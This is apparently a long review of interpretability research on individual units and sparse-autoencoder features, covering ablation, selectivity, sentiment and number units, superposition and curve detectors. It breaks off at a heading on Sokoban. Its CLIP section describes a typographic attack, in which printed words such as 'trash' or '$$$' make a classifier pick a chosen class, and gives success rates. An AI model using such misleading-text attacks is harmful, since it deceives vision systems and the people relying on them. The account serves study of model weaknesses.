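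*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extended the class-by-class approach to a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes. For each class, the researchers ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on that class. They ranked the units using training photographs and tested groups of them on other photographs. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

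| Units ablated | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The first column is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on ski resorts and on other scenes. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Averaged across classes, ablating the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, whereas keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 points.

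The experiment shows how few units are needed and that some of them have recognisable labels. It isn't surprising that these units matter, since the researchers chose them for their importance. The 20 units the researchers kept may seem more sufficient than they are, because most other scenes contain no snow and are easy to tell from a ski resort. A network with only those 20 units could hardly sort scenes into 365 classes.

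The units that best matched a concept were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched concepts less well. A snow unit, for example, helps the network recognise several kinds of scene, so it can be interpretable and useful without being very selective for any one class. This resolves part of the dispute, because class selectivity and interpretability are different properties, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

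### When other units do the same job

Suppose three units respond to beds and each outputs 1 for a photograph of a bedroom. The network answers "bedroom" if their sum is at least 1. Removing one unit leaves a sum of 2, and removing two leaves 1, so the answer stays the same. A single-unit experiment would therefore give each unit an importance of zero, although the network can't recognise the bedroom once all three are removed. Repeatedly removing the unit whose loss does the most damage would not reliably find this group either, because the first two removals have no effect.

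Redundancy of this kind could also distort comparisons between units. In the object classifier with 15 dog detectors, an unselective unit with no substitute could look more important than any single detector, even if the network relied heavily on the detectors as a group. A study by Amjad and colleagues, cited by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, fits this explanation. Removing single units gave the same result as in Morcos and colleagues' experiments, but removing many units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

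The measured importance of a unit depends partly on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that, in their CIFAR-10 networks, setting a unit to zero did significantly less damage than setting it to its average over many images, even though zero can be an unusual value.

Ablation can show that a trained network relies on a unit, but not that it needed to learn that unit, even if every substitute is also removed. The later layers learned their weights while the unit was present, so they may depend on it only because it was there. If the network had never developed a bed unit, training might have found another way to recognise bedrooms.

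### Training with more or less selectivity

To find out whether networks need selective units, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective. They added a term for the average selectivity of the units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. Training minimises the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ encourages selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ discourages it. The term leaves out the output layer, which has to be selective. These are the results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

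| Setting of $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant change from 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | not given | about 25% |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by about two points, and cutting it to a third did not significantly lower accuracy. Reducing it below about 0.10 lowered accuracy more and more. A similar network on CIFAR-10 did not improve, but its selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only two points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy on both datasets.

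A network might lower the penalty by spreading the same selectivity across several units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. Stronger penalties reduced this maximum too, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was about the same at every penalty strength, so information about classes was still easy to recover from combinations of units near the output.

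These experiments show that a classifier can reach its usual accuracy with much less class selectivity than it normally learns, but an ordinary classifier may still depend on its selective units. One AlexNet can depend on its bed unit even if another could be trained to work without one. The penalty also didn't directly target units for concepts such as snow, which can occur in many classes.

### A role early in training

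Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn so many selective units if those units are largely unnecessary. They followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three of the network's four main groups of layers but stayed high in the last.

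They ablated units at different stages of training, either in order of selectivity or at random. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, although the trend was less clear in the middle layers. Random removal did more damage than selective removal in both groups at every stage. In the last layers, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training. A general claim that selective units don't matter would therefore be wrong even for this one network.

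Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three groups of layers, with $\alpha$ set to −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the start did significantly worse than networks without it. Those that received it from the fifth epoch onwards, or after only one epoch, did almost as well as networks without it. When the researchers removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs.

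It is less certain why the timing matters. A penalty this strong could disrupt the start of training whether or not selective units are useful. With $\alpha$ at −1, the penalty's starting point made little difference, and strongly encouraging selectivity in the first epochs also harmed the network. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude early solution while the network behaves almost like a linear function. As support, they found that early and late layers had similar activations at that stage, but they say the mechanism remains unknown.

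### The sentiment unit

The best-known example of a single unit with a clear meaning comes from a text model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. It learned to predict each byte (roughly, each character) from those before it, and was given no labels marking reviews as positive or negative. One pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors.

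To see what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it and trained a linear classifier on the final values of its cells, with a penalty that favours using few units. When they inspected how much each unit contributed, they found one that closely followed sentiment. For film reviews from IMDB, its final values formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. As the network read a review, the unit's value rose and fell with the sentiment of the passage.

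A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. An earlier method trained directly on labelled reviews had reached 91.87%, and the best method at the time reached 94.09%. The unit developed without sentiment labels, although Radford and colleagues needed some to set the threshold.

The difference of 0.58 points shows that the remaining units add little when the sentiment unit is available. The researchers took this to suggest that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in that unit, but the other units could contain much of the same information. Similarly, a second accurate thermometer in a room adds almost nothing to the first, but could replace it. Training the classifier on only the other 4,095 units would show how much information about sentiment they contain.

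The researchers also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. With the value at 1, one sample began "Best hammock ever!" With the value at −1, one included a complaint that the package was "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since another sample at −1 began "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

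This is evidence that the unit influences the text the network generates, but there are only a handful of published samples and no count of how often the intervention succeeded. Holding the unit at an extreme value for a whole review is also abnormal, since its value usually changes with the text. Radford and colleagues did not ablate the unit, so they could not tell whether the network depended on it.

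Donnelly and Roegiest ablated the sentiment unit in 2019. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, report that this had "minimal impact on the network's ability to detect and label sentiment". In "Selectivity Considered Harmful" they call the effects equivocal, and Ranadive and colleagues call them mixed. None of these summaries gives figures or describes a large and consistent loss. A small effect would be compatible with the 92.30% result if other units also carry information about sentiment.

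It is also unclear why the network concentrated sentiment in one unit. Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment helps predict the next character of a review, and that the LSTM's separate gates for each cell may encourage this. They compare the unit to the quotation and line-length cells that Karpathy and colleagues found. The network's units were less useful outside their original subject matter. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the full set of units reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used counts of short phrases.

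### The number units

To predict the verb in "The boy near the cars greets the guy", a network must retain the information that "boy" is singular while it processes "cars". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used sentences like this to test an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form (here "greets") a higher probability than the wrong one ("greet").

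All 1,300 units were ablated one at a time, and only two of these ablations consistently brought accuracy on the harder sentences close to the chance level of 50%. Removing unit 776 had this effect when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 had it when the subject was singular.

| Beginning of sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100% | – | – |
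| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Each constructed condition contained 600 sentences with varied words, so the result doesn't depend on the words "boys" and "cars". The constructed sentences also revealed the role of unit 988, which had no comparable effect on the average over real sentences. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their main findings in networks with different starting weights and settings.

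The gates' activity shows how the units work. When a singular subject appears, unit 988 opens its input gate and stores the number. Its forget gate then stays near 1 and its input gate stays mostly closed, so "cars" can't overwrite the number. The output gate releases the stored number when the network has to predict the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Both units also have output connections that favour one verb form over the other.

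Neither unit was necessary for short sentences. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the network's other units. It worked for several words after the subject but gave the wrong answer once a noun with a different number appeared, because other units encoded the number of the most recent noun. Ablating ten of these short-range units reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of the same size. A test that used only easy sentences would have missed both long-range units, because the short-range units were enough to get those sentences right.

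The number units need a signal that controls when they store information and when they release it. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that tracked sentence structure and found one, unit 1150, whose value rose between a subject and its verb and dropped right after the verb. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that this pattern was consistent across various sentence constructions. Unit 1150 had exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative connections to their input gates. While active, it would therefore keep their stored information in place and block input from new nouns.

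The evidence for this controlling role is weaker than that for the number units. Ablating a group of syntax units reduced accuracy on most of the difficult sentence types, but ablating unit 1150 alone did not have an unusually large effect. If it controls the gates, other units can probably do much of the same work.

### What each design establishes about cause

The experiments answer different causal questions, and a positive result in one does not settle the others.

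| Design | What a clear effect establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one unit, as with the bed and number units | The trained network relies on it for those inputs | Whether training had to produce such a unit |
| Keep only a few units, as with ski resorts | In that layer, they are enough for the tested task | Whether the full network needs each of them |
| Fix a unit, as with sentiment | Changing it can change the output | How much it normally contributes |
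| Penalise selectivity during training | How accuracy depends on the selectivity a network learns | What selective units do in an ordinary network |
| Start the penalty at different times | When the penalty does harm | Whether the loss of selectivity causes the harm |

Lakretz and colleagues give the most complete account of a unit because they combine ablation with an analysis of its gates and connections, and use sentences designed to test long memory. The case for the sentiment unit is less complete because there is stronger evidence that it can steer the text than that the network depends on it.

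In "Towards falsifiable interpretability research", Leavitt and Morcos propose a stricter test for classifiers. If a network relies on units that respond to curves, ablating them should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are. The researcher would then ablate a combination of units that represents curves. If this reduces that accuracy more than ablating single units does, the network relies more on the combination.

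## Whether single units are the right things to examine

Leavitt and Morcos's test compares single units with a combination of units because a network could rely on either. At one position in an image, the activations of a layer with 256 units form a list of 256 numbers, or a vector. Each unit is one axis of the space that contains these vectors. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and the activation of image $x$ along direction $v$ is

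$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The next layer computes weighted sums anyway, so it can use any direction as easily as a single unit. It is therefore not obvious why the axes should mean more than other directions.

### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that meaning is in a layer's activation space as a whole and not in its individual units. They chose random directions in a layer and looked at the held-out images with the highest activation along each one. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the top photographs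 looked as coherent for random directions as for units.

They judged this by eye from a few images per direction. Images that look alike usually have similar activation vectors, so if one activates strongly along a direction, the others probably do too. The images with the highest activations can therefore look coherent even if the direction matches no concept. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that such images don't explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

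### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues tested the claim with dissection, which scores a unit on a whole labelled dataset. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. This is equivalent to rotating the axes, which changes the original vector $f(x)$ to $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is the rotation.

Full rotation reduced the number of concepts with at least one detector by 80%. The number should have stayed about the same if most directions were as meaningful as units. Among partial rotations, larger ones reduced the number more.

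The rotation did not remove any information. Suppose unit 1 responds to dogs and unit 2 to lamps. After a 45-degree rotation, the vector for a dog changes from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), and the vector for a lamp from (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71). The first number is now the same for both, but the two numbers together still distinguish dogs from lamps. Let $r = Qf(x)$ be the rotated vector and $g$ the rest of the network. Then $g(Q^{\top}r)$ undoes the rotation and gives the original output, so accuracy can't change.

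Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. A network can therefore perform well even if its units don't match concepts.

Their examples help explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The strongest image patches for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best head unit's.

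The experiment shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, but it doesn't show that units are the best directions. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically gives each unit a weight with magnitude about 1/16, so it mixes all the units. A well-chosen combination of units might still match a concept better than any single unit.

### Why a ReLU can favour the axes

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, suggest that the axes are special because a ReLU acts on each unit separately. They asked which changes before a nonlinearity $\sigma$ are equivalent to a change after it. A change $A$ qualifies if there is a $B$ such that

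$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

where both $A$ and $B$ are linear and reversible. For a ReLU, the only such changes are reordering the units and multiplying each one by a positive number. Doubling a value before the ReLU, for example, has the same effect as doubling it afterwards.

A rotation generally doesn't qualify. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so they remain different. If a 45-degree rotation comes before the ReLU, (1, −1) becomes (0, −1.41) and then (0, 0), so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart. Later layers can undo a rotation that comes after the ReLU, as in Bau and colleagues' experiment, but not always one that comes before it.

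This makes training more likely to align features with units, but does not guarantee it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis.

To test the explanation, Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment on three ImageNet networks. As the rotation increased, the share of units that matched concepts fell in a standard ResNet-50, but not in a version without the ReLU at the output of each block. The share rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this ReLU. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity matters, although the two networks without the ReLU started with far fewer matching units, so their share had less room to fall.

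Another experiment suggests that the match between units and features is only partial. Godfrey and colleagues joined the lower layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the upper layers of another, trained separately. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at all but one layer when the connection could only reorder and rescale units, and hardly fell when it could use any linear combination of them. The two networks had learned much the same information, but their units did not correspond one to one.

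### More features than units

Polysemantic units respond to unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, they arise because a network represents more features than it has units, by giving the features directions that are not quite at right angles. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog, though Elhage and colleagues say a satisfactory definition is hard to find.

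For example, two units can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. The directions could be (0.5, 0.87) for dogs, (−1, 0) for trees and (0.5, −0.87) for lamps. To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog signal | Tree signal | Lamp signal |
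|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 is polysemantic because it responds equally to dogs and lamps. The next layer can still identify any object that appears alone, because the ReLU removes the negative signals for the other two. When a dog and a lamp appear together, each signal is half as strong as it should be, and when all three objects appear, the signals cancel out. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If each object independently appears in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images with any of the objects contain more than one, so interference is rare.

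"Toy Models of Superposition" reports the same trade-off in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones separate axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

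These networks learned from artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Polysemantic units also don't prove superposition. In the rotated dog and lamp example, the first axis responds to both objects even though there are two dimensions for the two features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same general point and adds that methods designed to separate superposed features can find interpretable features even without superposition.

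### What the strongest inputs leave out

The nine photographs that most strongly activate a polysemantic unit may all show dogs, even if the unit also responds, slightly less strongly, to more photographs of lamps.

Activation maximisation can also mislead by mixing different kinds of image in one picture. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that the search for one unit in a fully connected layer kept producing a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever it started. Its remedy is a separate picture for each kind of image that excites the unit, made using the average of 15 similar photographs.

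Ablation has a related problem. In the three-feature example, the images that most excite unit 1 contain dogs or lamps. Setting the unit to zero reduces the signal for a dog or a lamp only from 1 to 0.75, but the signal for a tree from 1 to 0. Someone who knew only the unit's strongest images would not expect its removal to affect trees.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features directly. Training leaves the original network unchanged and usually works like this:

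1. Run many images through the network and record a layer's activation vectors. A convolutional layer provides one vector for each position.
2. Calculate a value for each feature, $f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot (x - b) + \beta_i)$, where $x$ is now an activation vector and $w_i$, $b$ and $\beta_i$ are learned.
3. Reconstruct the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.
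4. Adjust the learned values to reduce the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second encourages most features to be zero. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature values smaller.

In the three-feature example, the vector for a dog is (0.5, 0.87). Two features aligned with the units would need values of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of $1.37\lambda$. One feature in the dog direction needs a value of 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$, so training favours the dog direction. The penalty also makes the reconstruction too small. The best feature value for this vector is $1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the reconstruction is 90% of the correct length.

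A feature's value depends on the image, so researchers can visualise it with the same methods they use for units. They can collect dataset examples, or synthesise an image by passing the gradient back through the autoencoder and the network. To ablate a feature, they subtract $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the layer's activations.

### Curves in InceptionV1

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the first five layers studied in earlier work on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions. Gorton trained each on 5 billion activation vectors, sampled more often from positions with large activations, and visualised the features with synthesised images and with photographs from ten activation ranges. Using a range of activations reduces the risk of judging a feature only by its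 strongest examples.

Researchers already knew that some units in this network responded to curves at particular angles, but certain angles had no matching unit. Gorton tested the new features on artificial curves with different angles and radii. Some features closely matched known units, and others responded to several of the missing angles. This test gives stronger evidence than a set of photographs, because the researcher controls exactly what varies.

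The autoencoders also separated some mixed responses. One unit responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. Its two main features were a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Another unit responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder divided it into two single-curve features, but also kept a double-curve feature. In two other autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. The two curves may be separate features, but the penalty also affects which features the method finds.

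Gorton gives these cases as examples and does not claim to have measured how common they are. The main experiments also treated some branches separately. In a later autoencoder trained on all the branches of one layer, no feature was confined to the branch in question, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer could miss.

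### Editing a classifier through its features

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested whether such features affect a classifier's output. The main experiment used a ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs into ten classes. A simple autoencoder learned features from the 512 activations just before the output. To suppress a feature, Flovik reduced the final layer's weights:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha|c_j|)$$

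Here $w_{ij}$ connects unit $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the unit's weight in the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 2$, a unit with $|c_j| = 0.3$ keeps 40% of its influence, and any unit with $|c_j| \geq 0.5$ keeps none.

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. A "tower" feature often responded to both churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing it reduced accuracy only on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the classifier had other ways to recognise churches, such as stained glass. A feature, like a unit, can therefore be active for a class without being necessary for it.

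The edits show that these directions affect the output, but not that a sparse autoencoder is the only way to find them. Another method suppressed the class just as well without an autoencoder, by changing the weights using the activations from a single church photograph. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the features were less distinct (one responded to babies, boys and girls), and strong edits had more side effects.

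Other studies have used larger vision models. For example, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features could reliably steer a diffusion model's output.

### Features that change between training runs

If a feature belongs to the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give theoretical reasons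 for the instability and propose a more stable design.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that most of the effect comes from the stable features. Individual unstable features have little effect, but together they reflect small groups of dimensions that recur across autoencoders. For example, two autoencoders might find the same plane but represent it with different axes. This fits Flovik's finding that suppressing the main feature for churches had almost the same effect in each of ten autoencoders, even though they had learned different features.

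Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured whether this holds more widely in two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings and paired every sampled feature with the feature in each other autoencoder whose direction was the best match under a one-to-one pairing. Li then ablated the two features separately. If the ablations change the network's output by $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the error is

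$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, so a match with the right effect at half the strength would just pass. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second autoencoder with one whose directions were random. Many features therefore have reproducible effects, but in some settings most do not.

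Two features can point the same way but be active in different parts of an image, so similar directions are not enough to show that the features match. Li copied the autoencoders, keeping every direction but changing when each one was active, and none of the pairs passed.

### Reconstruction error and verification

An autoencoder also leaves out part of the layer's activity. The table gives Li's results for two settings with 6,144 features each. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses, and the number of active features is the average in use at one position.

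| Autoencoder | DINOv2, unexplained | DINOv2, active features | SigLIP, unexplained | SigLIP, active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10.5% | 552 | 9.6% | 223 |
| Fixed random directions | 18.5% | 1,177 | 14.0% | 929 |

The missing 10% could contain something the network relies on. A low error also isn't good evidence that the features are meaningful, because random directions reconstruct more than 80% of the variation, though they need many more active features.

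Describing a feature only by its direction may be too simple, because its effect may also depend on its strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations, which leaves their direction unchanged, can switch units in later layers on or off.

Features are no easier to verify than units. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test, but the evidence still comes from top images, synthesised pictures, labels and interventions, with all their weaknesses. Li could not tell whether matched features kept the same name, because the available object labels applied to too few of them. There are usually more features than units to check, and each feature depends on the autoencoder's size, penalty and starting weights. A researcher who studies a feature therefore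 also has to show that it isn't a product of one autoencoder's training, whereas a unit is part of the network itself.

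## Case studies that test one unit in several ways

A unit is part of the network itself, so researchers can study the same unit with several methods. Studies of curve detectors in InceptionV1, units in CLIP and a network that plays a puzzle game each combined several kinds of evidence and tested what the first pictures or measurements had suggested.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. They claim that each unit responds to curves near its own preferred angle, regardless of colour or texture, that it has no meaningful second function, and that the ten together cover every angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments for these claims, each against a different rival explanation.

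| Evidence | Result | Rival explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | Always curves, even when the search rewards variety | The unit responds to something that accompanies curves |
| Dataset examples at all strengths | Clear curves at high activations, flawed ones at lower activations | The unit responds to something else when less active |
| Drawn curves | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average | The unit needs a particular object or texture |
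| Rotated photographs | As one unit's activation falls, the next unit's rises | The ten units detect unrelated things |
| Weights into the units | Most of the input comes from simpler curve and line detectors | The unit has a second, hidden cause |
| Weights out of the units | Later units for circles and spirals use them as expected | Nothing in the network uses the units |
| Detectors built by hand | Responses close to the originals' | The account of the weights leaves out something essential |

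The dataset examples took the most manual work. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images for unit 379 without seeing its activations. He sorted them into curves near the preferred angle, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations well, but strong activations were extremely rare. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images counted as curves produced little or no activation.

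Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each range of activations by its contribution to the unit's average output. For example, 90 images that each produce an output of 10 contribute as much as three images that each produce 300. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output.

They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. To check, they calculated how much each unit in the layer below had contributed to unit 379's value before the ReLU. Pictures synthesised from these contributions showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. The explanation is plausible, but the check uses the network's own activations to correct the human labels, so the 55% figure is more independent.

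Drawing the stimuli let the researchers control angle and curvature, which they couldn't do with photographs. They also drew corners, because a unit that responded to any shape at the right angle would respond as strongly to a corner as to a curve. The curve unit responded more weakly to corners, and its activation rose as the researchers rounded them off. The drawings also revealed a weakness in the unit, whose activation could shift by several standard deviations after barely visible changes in angle or curvature. Units that respond to two curves at once help fill the gaps that the ten curve units leave at some angles, as do the sparse autoencoder features that Gorton found later.

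The weights show how the units work. Olah and colleagues describe the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same preferred angle. The positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. Suppose the five positions along the curve have a weight of 1 and the other 20 have a weight of −0.2. Five short pieces of curve at the positions along the curve then add up to 5, while five at random positions add up to 0.2 on average. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same curve.

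Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this account in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by building a small network with weights set by hand. Its units responded to drawn curves of various angles and radii roughly as the original units did. The rule the researchers had read from the original weights is therefore enough to approximate those responses, though the match may not extend to photographs.

Olah and colleagues accept that a rare second cause of activation is possible and that they don't understand many of the smaller weights. None of their seven arguments measures how the ten units affect the network's final answer.

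### Written words and CLIP's multimodal units

CLIP is a model trained to match images with text from the internet. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of its image-processing part. For each unit, they looked at synthesised images, dataset examples and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. One unit responded to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings, and to the printed word "spider". Goh and colleagues use "multimodal" for units that respond to both pictures and text.

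Some synthesised images also contained words, but these are weak evidence because the researchers could steer the search towards a theme such as text or faces. The printed words are a better test because the picture contains nothing else.

Labelling images at every level of activation changed the description of at least one unit. The images that activated it most strongly showed the flags and names of African countries. But among more than 400 labelled images, moderate activations, which are much more common than strong ones, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown.

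If printed words activate the same units as objects do, a misleading label should change a classifier's answer. This prediction came only partly from the pictures of units. According to the article's contribution notes, Radford had noticed that CLIP was reading text and using it to classify images, and he then proposed the attack with misleading labels. The units' responses helped identify words to try. One unit responded to both piggy banks and "$$$", and another to both waste containers and "trash".

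Goh and colleagues printed the chosen text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ran the images through a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the top answer, and excluded images that already had that answer. Without added text, the classifier was right for 74.2% of images.

| Printed text | Target class | Source of the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
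|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Units | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | Search of class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Units | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | Units | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks the researchers found succeeded 97% of the time, and handwritten labels on real objects often worked too. So many answers changed to the one class that matched the text that the errors can't be explained just by the text covering part of the photograph. "Meow" and "$$$" don't name their target classes, so the classifier can't simply have matched the printed text to the class name in those cases. The researchers chose words that looked promising, so a typical word would probably be less effective.

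The attack doesn't show that a particular unit is responsible, because printed text changes many units at once. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) describes the "$$$" attack as forcing a "finance" unit to activate. One could test that explanation by ablating the unit while the text is still in the picture and checking whether the attack succeeds less often. Goh and colleagues did intervene directly on emotion units, feeding CLIP a blank image and raising the activation of the unit most closely linked to an emotion word. They confirmed that the image's score for that word increased. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports a related result, that altering multimodal units in a different kind of model could remove concepts from image captions.

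Models newer than the original CLIP also have this weakness. *SCAM* (2025) compared photographs that contained misleading text with versions that had the text removed. The text significantly shifted the models' answers, and digitally added words were as effective as words physically present in the scene.

### A network that plays Sokoban

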